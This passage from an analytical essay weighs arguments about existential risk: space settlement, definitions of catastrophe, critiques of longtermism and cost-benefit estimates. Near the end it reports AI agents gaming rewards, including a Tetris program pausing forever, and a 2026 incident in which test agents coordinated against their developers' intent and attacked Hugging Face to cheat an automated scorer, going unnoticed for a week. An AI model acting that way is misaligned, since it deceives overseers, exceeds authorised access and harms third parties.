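These results depend heavily on the inputs. In the model with the highest chance of a biological catastrophe, and with a total risk of 1 per cent, spending that helps only in this century costs $13 to $50 per year of life. Work on pandemics can therefore be cost-effective without a time of perils, provided that pandemics pose a high risk and most other threats pose little.

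### Would settlement lower the risk?

A catastrophe ends humanity only if it reaches everyone. Suppose there are ten settlements, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given century. The chance of losing all ten in one century is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of something that destroys every settlement at once, the total risk is about 1 per cent, and adding more settlements barely lowers it. At that level of risk, the gain in the two-century column of the first table falls from 160 centuries to 1.6. The argument for settlement therefore depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe is to strike every settlement at once.

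Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, so settlement would protect us well against them. But Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural hazards at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. He thinks most of the danger comes from human inventions, especially engineered pandemics and AI systems with the wrong goals. *High risk, low reward* questions whether a few colonists on Mars would defeat a machine that had taken over the Earth. People around distant stars might have years of warning, but nobody will live there for a very long time, and the table shows how much we lose by a long wait.

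Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that distance would protect at least some settlers. War between planets would be slow and difficult, and there would be little to fight over. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, he suggests, because they hardly interact. A hostile AI system could send itself across space as a signal, but somebody would have to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and they might refuse all contact. Others might have powerful AI systems to guard against deception. Humanity would still have a long future if only a few settlements survived.

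Readers of Rendall's post reasonably objected that a hostile machine wouldn't need a receiver if it could send an armed probe, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. He answers that settlers could see a probe coming, and that an attacker would need strange motives to pursue such isolated people across the solar system. But the usual explanation for why an AI system might kill everyone on Earth is that it would be seeking resources, and it might seek Pluto's too. Rendall also imagines settlements that survive with Stone Age technology, which would be impossible anywhere people need machines to breathe.

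Isolation also doesn't protect settlers from one another. If they keep dangerous technology, their risk may stay high. Suppose ten isolated settlements each have a 20 per cent risk per century. The chance that at least one lasts twenty centuries is about 11 per cent, and the chance that at least one lasts fifty is about 1 in 7,000. To avoid dying out, the settlements have to found new ones faster than they lose old ones. At this level of risk, each survivor would have to found a new one about every four centuries.

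Rendall does show that Thorstad was too quick to treat settlement as nearly useless against human-made hazards. A colony that could outlast a nuclear winter and then send people back to Earth would help even if it depended on Earth in the long run. This is a reason to expect somewhat less risk, but most of the value in the table depends on risk falling at least a thousandfold.

### Other routes to safety

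Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. We might build institutions that give more weight to future generations, or that make countries act together. Thorstad asks how much this could achieve. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to care about everyone instead of only its own people, it would care about twenty times as many people. For India or China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Suppose, generously, that the risk per century fell twentyfold within two centuries, from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would still be worth only 1.6 centuries.

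Building lasting institutions that lower risk in every century would do more good than lowering it in only one. Cutting the risk per century from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would add an expected 45 centuries to humanity's future. That would be a remarkable achievement, and people could pursue it without leaving Earth, but the gain is still far short of the thousands of centuries on which Newberry's total is based.

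A more precise argument comes from economics. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a model in which the risk at any time is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is what society produces for consumption, H is what it produces for safety, and the other letters are constants. As people become richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they ought to move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions the risk first rises and then falls towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

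Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it fits the hazards people fear most. Engineered pandemics and dangerous AI systems come from new technology more than from consumption. Safety research can also create danger, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could push them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety. Society may spend less, because each country would prefer others to pay and voters tend to care more about the next few years than the next thousand.

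Advanced AI might lower the risk much sooner. Bostrom has suggested that it could put civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage all the other hazards. If this happened within two centuries, humanity might reach a safe future without settling space, and the machines wouldn't need to be conscious. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad limits his doubts to arguments that don't appeal to AI, and he leaves AI out of the later paper because the questions are too difficult to resolve there. That is a large omission, as Rendall says, since many people who expect a time of perils expect AI either to end it or to destroy humanity. But this route also relies on a technology nobody has built, and a single power that nobody can challenge might misuse its control.

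Space technology may still be necessary for the longest futures. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid impact large enough to end humanity has a probability of about one in a hundred million per year. Over a million years, the probability is about 1 per cent, which hardly affects Newberry's total for Earth. Over Bostrom's billion years, we should expect about ten such impacts, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 20,000. The annual estimate is uncertain because nobody has studied well enough how many people would survive. But people could deflect asteroids without living in space, so this hazard doesn't show that we need settlements.

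### Could settlement make things worse?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space settlement would increase existential risk. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) summarises his reasons. Rival settlements could fight more violent wars and use asteroids as weapons. They might also abandon limits on dangerous technology, fall under tyrants, grow so different from people on Earth that neither side trusted the other, or create dangers nobody has foreseen.

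Émile Torres made a related argument in 2018. As people spread through space, they would divide into many species with different bodies, minds and beliefs. No government could keep the peace over such distances, so every civilisation would live in fear of the others, causing suffering on an enormous scale. An analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires gives the point about government some support. It suggests that a state can't work if a message takes more than about three months to cross it. A message to Mars would arrive well within that limit, but one to the nearest star after the Sun would take more than four years, even at the speed of light.

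Ćirković replies that Torres treats every kind of settlement alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, and a colony on Mars is no more likely to turn into a hostile species than people on Earth are. The worst scenarios concern settlers thousands of light-years apart, who would also find it hardest to attack one another. Defenders would have a great advantage over an army that had travelled for centuries, and anyone who wanted resources could take one of the billions of undefended stars. He also rejects the idea of a weapon that destroys galaxies, because pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release.

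His other main argument is weaker. He expects minds that no longer evolve by natural selection to lose the aggression it produced. But he also argues that a machine devoted to making spaceships would outcompete one devoted to making paperclips and leave more descendants. That is a form of selection, and it might favour aggression too. Torres's settlers also fight out of fear, and having plenty of undefended stars wouldn't make them less afraid.

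Distance might also protect them less than Ćirković thinks. Each of the fast probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan carries about 9 × 10^20 joules when it leaves the launcher, equivalent to more than 200,000 megatons of TNT. A civilisation that could launch billions of them to settle the universe could also aim some at a planet. At 80 per cent of light speed, a probe from ten light-years away would take twelve and a half years to arrive, and its target would see the launch only two and a half years before the impact.

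Ćirković has a better reply to the claim that diversity causes war. People on Earth may also alter their bodies and minds, and they would be much closer to their enemies. If diversity leads to war, we would have to suppress it here as well, which he finds repugnant. Gottlieb similarly argues that settlers could use asteroids as weapons but could also deflect natural ones from more places, so we have to compare the two effects before we can say whether settlement would raise the total risk. He concludes, with little confidence, that we should settle space.

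If Torres is right, settlement also changes what V means, because a large future might be a bad one. Gottlieb describes comparing how much happiness we expect for each unit of suffering with how much we would need to outweigh it. Someone who expects three units of happiness for each unit of suffering, but thinks five are needed to outweigh it, should expect the future to be bad on balance, and worse the larger it is. That person might oppose space settlement and still want to prevent a nuclear war for the sake of the people it would kill.

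## Does the definition of existential risk assume a technological future?

Someone who expects space settlement to bring war or suffering may hope that humanity stays on Earth. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, that person may be hoping for an existential catastrophe. Critics conclude that the field's first definition included a belief in a high-technology future, before anyone had estimated a probability or counted future lives.

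### Four kinds of catastrophe

Bostrom's definition covers lost potential as well as extinction, and in 2013 he sorted the possible catastrophes into four classes:

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered pandemic kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilisation collapses for good, or stops advancing |
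| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that rules out most of the good it could have achieved | Machines without experiences replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | A mature civilisation destroys itself in a war |

Every row refers to technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. On this scheme, a future without maturity is always a catastrophe, though Bostrom doesn't think maturity is enough for a good future, since a mature civilisation can still go badly wrong.

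In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace Bostrom's original 2002 definition of existential risk, with its goal of posthumanity, to the total view and to transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.

### A just and contented Earth

Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. They are healthy, treat one another fairly and enjoy their lives, but they never reach technological maturity. About 10^16 people live good lives before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

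This is permanent stagnation, so Bostrom's scheme counts it as an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a future much like this one falls into the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. On the total view, the two outcomes are also almost equally bad, so a defender who holds that view can't reply that they share a category but differ greatly in badness. If humanity could have filled the reachable universe with 10^32 people, extinction now would lose all of those lives, and the contented Earth would lose all but one in ten quadrillion.

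It also matters why people don't develop further. They might be unable to, perhaps because they have used up an essential resource, or they might be free to but choose not to in every generation. Bostrom's description of stagnation covers both cases, because humanity never reaches maturity in either. His general definition fits the second case badly, since people who could still change their minds have not lost their potential, and nobody could identify when the catastrophe happened.

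Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By "humanity" he doesn't mean only our species, as *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains, and by "potential" he means the whole set of futures open to us. On this definition, people who keep the option of further development seem to be safe. Yet Ord also warns against a world that completely renounces technological progress, because natural hazards would eventually destroy it. That reason doesn't apply here, since these people last for a billion years. (They would have to deflect several large asteroids in that time, so they can't be living very simply.)

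If people permanently lose the option, whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much the lost futures were worth. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) suggests that a definition based on lost potential is equivalent to this one under the best interpretation of "potential".

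Let q be the probability that humanity would otherwise have settled the reachable universe, and assume that if it didn't, it would have had the contented billion years on Earth. An event that rules out settlement then removes about

q × 10^32 / (q × 10^32 + 10^16)

of the expected number of lives. This is more than half whenever q is above one in ten quadrillion. Anyone who accepts the total view and gives settlement even a tiny chance therefore has to call the event a catastrophe. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, an online discussion of the 2015 definition, accepts this. The commenter says we normally want to include getting stuck without further progress, even if billions of people go on to live good lives.

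Someone who is certain that settlement is impossible gets the opposite result from the same formula. Suppose this person thinks humanity has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years on Earth and will otherwise die out soon. The expected number of future lives is then about 10^14, and an event that guaranteed the contented billion years would raise it a hundredfold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a very large gain of this kind a "eucatastrophe". So two people who share a moral theory and a definition can disagree about whether to fear or hope for the same event, because they disagree about technology.

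An extinction-only definition avoids most of this. Greaves considers one that covers only the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth. She includes the word "premature" because humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy. The contented billion years are not a catastrophe on this definition, but their end might be. The extinction was premature if people could have moved to another star, but not if leaving was never possible. So even the simplest definition needs some assumption about technology to settle this case.

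| Definition | Contented Earth, unable to develop further | Contented Earth, free to develop but never does | Permanent world tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four classes | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Ord's lost potential | Catastrophe, if the lost futures were worth enough | Probably not | Catastrophe |
| Lost expected value, settlement possible | Catastrophe on the total view | Catastrophe once people are almost certain never to change course | Catastrophe |
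| Lost expected value, settlement impossible | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Extinction only | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |

The right-hand column shows why few researchers define existential risk as extinction alone. Greaves also mentions a nuclear war whose survivors never escape subsistence farming, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. None of these involves space settlement or software minds.

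### Why the choice of definition matters

The definitions disagree most when safety requires giving up technology. Imagine a permanent worldwide ban that would remove every danger and guarantee the contented billion years. Without the ban, humanity has a chance s of surviving to settle the reachable universe, and otherwise dies out. Someone who wants only to prevent extinction should support the ban. Someone who maximises expected value on the total view should oppose it whenever

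s × 10^32 > 10^16

which means whenever s is above one in ten quadrillion. This person would choose a 99.9999 per cent chance of extinction over a billion good years on Earth.

Cremer and Kemp describe this as a trap in which we have to build the technologies that endanger us, because failing to build them would itself be an existential catastrophe. They quote Bostrom's remark from 2002 that "without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil." Bostrom says this follows from how he defined existential risk. The remark gives no independent reason to think that a less technological society would be a disaster.

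However, this problem arises only for a permanent ban. Bostrom's argument about delay implies that, on the total view, even a pause of millions of years could be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Writers who oppose a ten-year pause in AI development therefore can't appeal to the definition and need a practical reason, such as doubt that governments could enforce the pause.

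### Cremer and Kemp's criticisms

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together, these imply that a future of maximal technology could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. They concede that unpopularity doesn't make a moral view wrong, but argue that a small group shouldn't use one contested view to decide which risks everyone will run. That is a fair criticism of how people make policy, but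 it doesn't address the reasoning about future lives.

Cremer and Kemp's criticisms of method are more damaging. They object that nobody has said how large a fraction of expected value a catastrophe has to destroy, or how sure we must be that the loss is permanent, so two careful researchers could classify the same event differently. They also object to the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity reaches safety first and then holds a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. If we don't yet know what our potential is, they ask, how can we tell what threatens it? Ord could reply that extinction would end almost any good future, whatever we later decide to value, and Cremer and Kemp roughly accept this. But the reply doesn't help with stagnation, where people disagree about whether anything of value is lost.

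They also object to studying hazards one at a time. Disaster researchers ask how exposed and vulnerable people are to a hazard, and what harm the response to it might do. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might never threaten humanity directly, but if a war stopped it for many years, the warming it had prevented would arrive quickly, while people were struggling to recover from the war. A researcher who asked only whether each hazard could kill everyone might miss this combination.

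Cremer and Kemp think the field wrongly treats new technology as unstoppable. They cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, a tactic the United States had tried during the Vietnam War. The treaty seems to have discouraged further research. One such case disproves the claim that no technology can be stopped, though countries may find it easier to give up a weapon that never worked well than one that promises a decisive advantage.

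They distrust expected values built from guessed probabilities, partly because a number makes a personal judgement look like a measurement. Numbers are also easy to misread. Bostrom's 10^54 counts years of life, but they give it as a number of people, which overstates his estimate a hundredfold. They also fear that extreme threats will be used to justify extreme measures. In 2019 Bostrom discussed a system in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones so that officials could stop anyone about to build a weapon able to destroy civilisation. A government might adopt such a system when there was no danger, or keep it long after the danger had passed.

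They propose dividing the subject. Philosophers would study how bad extinction would be and, separately, which kinds of society are worth having. Scientists would study what causes global catastrophes and what could turn one into extinction, without first agreeing on an ideal future. This works well for estimating probabilities, since the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth is the same whether or not anyone hopes to settle Mars. But how much a government should spend on preventing an impact also depends on what people think they would lose.

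Cremer and Kemp would leave such decisions to citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies. This would protect living people from a small group's enthusiasms. But future people can't take part in these assemblies, and longtermists think they make up almost everyone affected.

### The movement behind the ideas

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the critic of space settlement, broadened the criticism to the origins of these ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians wanted technology to overcome limits such as ageing, singularitarians look forward to an explosion of machine intelligence, and cosmists hope to spread through space. The rationalists are an online community interested in reasoning and AI. Gebru and Torres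 argue that these movements share members and funders, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and inspired the race to build AI systems with general abilities.

The history may explain why some questions received so much attention and money. It can't show that extinction would be a small loss or that computers can't have experiences, because true and false theories can have the same origins. Torres appears to accept this, writing with Beard that the rarity of transhumanist and total utilitarian views limits the field's appeal while "not necessarily undermining the truth of its claims."

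Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Longtermists who fear AI could agree completely, since this argument makes AI look more dangerous and gives a reason to build narrower machines.

Grba also mixes criticism of people with criticism of their arguments. He calls fantasies of omnipotence and immortality infantile, and suggests that a taste for science fiction among engineers may be a sign of insensitivity to the real world. But he also objects that Bostrom explains how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how such a program would come to exist. That objection doesn't depend on anyone's character, and an answer to it would have to describe the technology.

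The science writer Adam Becker combines both approaches in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces social problems to technical ones, makes its believers rich and, like a religion, promises to overcome death. This gives readers a reason to check the believers' claims carefully, and Becker checks several himself. He points out that even just after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, Earth was a better place to live than Mars is now, which suggests that shelters on Earth would protect us from asteroids more cheaply than a Mars colony would.

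He also attacks the idea that space would allow unlimited growth. Jeff Bezos has warned that we will run out of energy on Earth and imagined a trillion people living across the solar system. But if our energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, we would need the Sun's entire output within about 1,500 years, and would soon be short of energy again. This is a good reply to Bezos, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's totals, in which the number of people on each planet stays the same.

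### Would the larger future be better?

The contented Earth is a catastrophe only if the lost futures would have been good. Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, doubts that they would have been. He objects to a moral argument he finds in the work of Will MacAskill and others, that we should settle space because far more people could then live. He doesn't oppose going to space in general.

Tabas thinks that making this case means accepting what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. In the test case, the future with 10^32 settlers would be better than the contented Earth on this view even if each settler's life were only slightly more than one ten-quadrillionth as good as a life on that Earth.

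Tabas goes too far when he says the argument would hold even if all those people had the worst lives imaginable. On the total view, a life with more suffering than happiness makes the world worse, so 10^32 terrible lives would be a disaster. MacAskill also expects a flourishing civilisation. But Tabas is right that people often give the number of settlers without saying much about their lives. He cites a scientist who studied an astronaut after a year in orbit and thinks that travellers to Mars will need protection engineered into their bodies. He also quotes descriptions of uploaded minds living in swarms of microscopic robots, a life he can't believe anyone would choose.

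He admits that better technology might make such lives pleasant. His deeper claim is that a life or a civilisation gets its meaning partly from ending. If he is right, endless survival isn't an ideal, and a billion good years followed by a peaceful end might be a success. But this wouldn't be a reason to end sooner, and a civilisation around other stars would end too. His demand that settlement should improve people's lives is easier to defend, and a longtermist could accept it by giving quality of life more weight than the total view does.

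### Papers on AI

Some critics have examined how researchers argue instead of who they are. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed academic papers about existential risk from AI. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 entries, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of those 81.

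They found a fragmented literature with many bold claims and little evidence for them, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. Many papers describe AI as a rival to humans, a tradition that goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Others define dangerous AI by its motives or self-awareness. One predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another divides history into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious. Few papers discuss the companies that own the systems, or the infrastructure and politics on which AI depends.

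These findings count against the arguments, at least in the papers concerned. A machine doesn't need experiences to be dangerous, so a forecast that assumes the danger begins only when machines become conscious could miss it. But the review covers only journal articles in English, and Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. The sample therefore leaves out many of the arguments that persuaded people to worry about AI. A review of this kind can show that people have argued badly for a conclusion, but not how likely the conclusion is.

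Who the researchers are does matter when their judgement is the only evidence. If ten people independently estimate the risk from AI at 10 per cent, their agreement is some evidence for that figure, but it may be little better than one person's opinion if they all read the same books, have the same friends and depend on the same donors. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field is narrow therefore weakens guesses such as Bostrom's 1 per cent much more than it weakens a calculation that anyone can check.

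### Potential without expansion

Concern about human extinction is also older than the outlook these critics attack. Beard and Torres describe a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. More recently, a growing number of researchers have set aside or opposed the goal of maximising future value, and many of them study how failures in food, climate and politics could combine. But Beard and Torres, whose history goes up to 2020, estimate that a large portion of researchers, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. So although the field includes other views, defenders cannot claim that the expansive one is marginal.

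"Potential" can also have a narrower meaning. Bostrom argues that we don't know what is ultimately valuable, so we should keep our options open until we understand more. A person could accept this and still care only about options on Earth. On this view, a permanent tyranny would destroy humanity's potential because people could no longer correct their mistakes. The contented billion years would fulfil that potential.

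Anyone who adopts the narrower meaning has to keep to it when counting lives. They can't consistently say that a happy future on Earth fulfils our potential and then multiply a cut in risk by 10^52 lives. They may also need to change the probabilities. Ord's one-in-six estimate for the next hundred years is for the destruction of humanity's potential as he understands it, although Cremer and Kemp note that journalists often report it as the chance of extinction. Someone who wouldn't mind a peaceful end to technological progress should subtract that outcome's share of the one in six.

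## Can existential risk be a priority without these assumptions?

Someone who leaves space settlement and software minds out of humanity's potential can still fear a pandemic that kills everyone now alive. The stakes of an existential risk are what we would lose in a catastrophe, and the hazard is what might cause it. Either can be speculative without the other. Nuclear weapons already exist, but the stakes of a nuclear war become very speculative if we count 10^52 future lives among its victims. Nobody has seen an AI system seize power, but the eight billion people it might kill are already here. We can therefore set the vast future aside and ask how much effort the hazards deserve for the sake of people alive today.

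### What governments already pay to save lives

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, answer this question for the United States. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on people who might live in the far future, because many voters don't believe it would be a terrible loss if those people never existed. So they use standard cost–benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

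The method depends on the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this by asking people how much they would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, or by looking at the extra wages people get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Most people would not accept that sum in return for certain death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

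Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, and a programme lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The programme saves 0.001 × 330 million = 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, the programme is worth $3.3 trillion, not counting anyone yet to be born.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so they give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points then saves about 181,500 Americans, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They also assume that the government pays everything now and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year, the highest rate American regulators use:

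$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley list measures that they think would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and reduce the risk by at least that much. These include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that searches wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley expect a larger cut in risk, of 0.5 percentage points. The benefits would then be more than 20 times the cost, if each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent.

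### How the result depends on the hazard

No event has ever killed five billion people, so Shulman and Thornley can't take the risk from a historical record. They rely mostly on published estimates, including some from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts:

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% for a full-scale war | Shulman and Thornley: about 3%. Metaculus: 11% by 2070 |
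| Engineered pandemic | 3% for an existential catastrophe | Metaculus: 7.6% by 2100 for one that cuts the population by a tenth |
| AI | 10% for an existential catastrophe | Median AI researcher: 5% for extinction or permanent loss of control |

Ord's three figures add up to about a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe within a century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

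On their cautious assumptions, a $400 billion programme is worth funding if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the risk is 1.85 per cent, the programme has to remove about a thirtieth of it, which seems achievable. If the true risk is ten times smaller, it has to remove a third. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the programme costs more than it is worth even if it removes the risk completely. We could ignore an error of that size if we counted 10^52 future lives, but not if we count only living Americans.

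Repeating the calculation for each hazard gives very different results. The measures against pandemics account for about $300 billion of the cost, while Shulman and Thornley expect those against nuclear war and AI to cost no more than about $10 billion each.

| Hazard | Ord's risk per decade, if constant | Cost of the measures | Share of the risk they must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.51% | $10 billion | 0.3% |
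| Engineered pandemic | 0.30% | $300 billion | 15% |
| AI | 1.05% | $10 billion | 0.15% |

The AI measures are so cheap that they could pass a cost-benefit test even if the risk were a hundredth of Ord's estimate, provided they removed about 15 per cent of that risk. It is harder to know whether they would reduce the risk at all. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do, and safety research could also speed up dangerous technology.

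### Are the hazards speculative too?

Critics of far-future arguments can fairly ask whether claims about the hazards are any better supported than claims about the stakes. In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord breaks down his one-in-six estimate. He puts the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, the risk from existing human activities at about 30 times that (about 0.3 per cent), and the risk from emerging technologies at about 50 times more again (about 15 per cent). Without emerging technologies, the total falls to about 1 in 320. Nearly all of his estimate therefore concerns technologies that were still developing when he made it, and he doesn't expect all his readers to arrive at the same figures.

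The risk of nuclear war takes the least speculation to establish. The weapons exist, and declassified records describe many accidents and false alarms. But estimates of the risk still vary widely. The engineer Martin Hellman, cited by Shulman and Thornley, estimates the annual chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. Over a century, that is a 2 to 39 per cent chance.

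The death toll is uncertain as well. Smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years, and one estimate puts the average number of deaths from the resulting famine at 5.5 billion. Other researchers doubt that the cooling would be so severe. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still billions. Even billions of deaths would not necessarily lead to extinction, and Ord gives nuclear war only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century.

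An engineered pandemic would combine things that have already happened separately. Laboratories have leaked pathogens, governments have run biological weapons programmes, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents. COVID-19 reached almost every community, and untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it. Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why an engineered disease couldn't spread as widely as COVID-19 and be as deadly as untreated rabies. That is a reasonable argument that the danger is possible, but it doesn't establish how probable it is.

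A footnote in the paper contains a better argument for most of the spending. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the chance of one is about 1 per cent a year. If the measures prevented a fifth of such pandemics, they would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost. The risk of another pandemic like COVID-19 can therefore justify the most expensive part of the programme, even if nobody ever engineers a pathogen that could end civilisation.

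AI is the most speculative of the three hazards, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge. Ord reaches his 10 per cent estimate by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe. Neither figure comes from a record of similar cases. Surveys of researchers don't help much, because small changes in the wording of an earlier survey produced implausible changes in the answers.

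But the argument begins with a failure that engineers have observed many times, in which developers reward a system for good results and it finds an unintended way to get the reward. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Shulman and Thornley write that such failures had mattered little so far, because people could switch off or correct the systems.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Of these, 700 joined the attack. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked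 so that they could cheat on a test. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

The attack is strong evidence that AI systems can take coordinated, unauthorised action that their developers fail to notice in time. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test, they were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products, and people regained control. In a report the month before, METR (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached, but it knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

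Suppose that before the attack someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI systems would ever work together against their developers' wishes, and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if they did. The attack would raise this person's estimate of the overall risk from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. To raise it further, they would need evidence about the later steps, such as whether AI systems will try to take power and whether people could stop them.

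### What people alive today would not pay for

Cost–benefit analysis doesn't support every measure that someone worried about extinction might want. For example, governments could build sealed colonies, perhaps deep underground, and train the residents to rebuild civilisation. A colony would save at most a small fraction of the people now alive, so it is a poor way to protect them, but it might allow humanity to recover. Governments could also pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, and cover the cost by cutting pensions, medical care and parks.

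Shulman and Thornley argue that strong longtermism would require a government to impose sacrifices like these, and that voters would never accept them. This is a good reason for a government not to adopt such a policy, but it doesn't refute longtermism. Many people think foreigners matter as much as their fellow citizens, yet believe there are limits to what a government may take from its citizens to help foreigners. A longtermist could accept similar limits on what we must give up for future people.

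Some voters would pay for refuges anyway. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count citizens' willingness to pay for their moral commitments, including the survival of humanity. If each American contributed $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost–benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because further measures achieve less and less. In an invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance of an outbreak of an engineered disease and a 10 per cent chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research halves the first probability, lowering the total to 0.5 per cent. Early detection then halves the second, but lowers the total by only another 0.25 percentage points,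 half as much as it would alone. This is a fairly modest loss, and on the total view 0.25 percentage points would still be worth an enormous amount. The claim that the two policies would reduce risk by nearly the same amount therefore depends mostly on their judgement about which measures are left.

### How high a priority?

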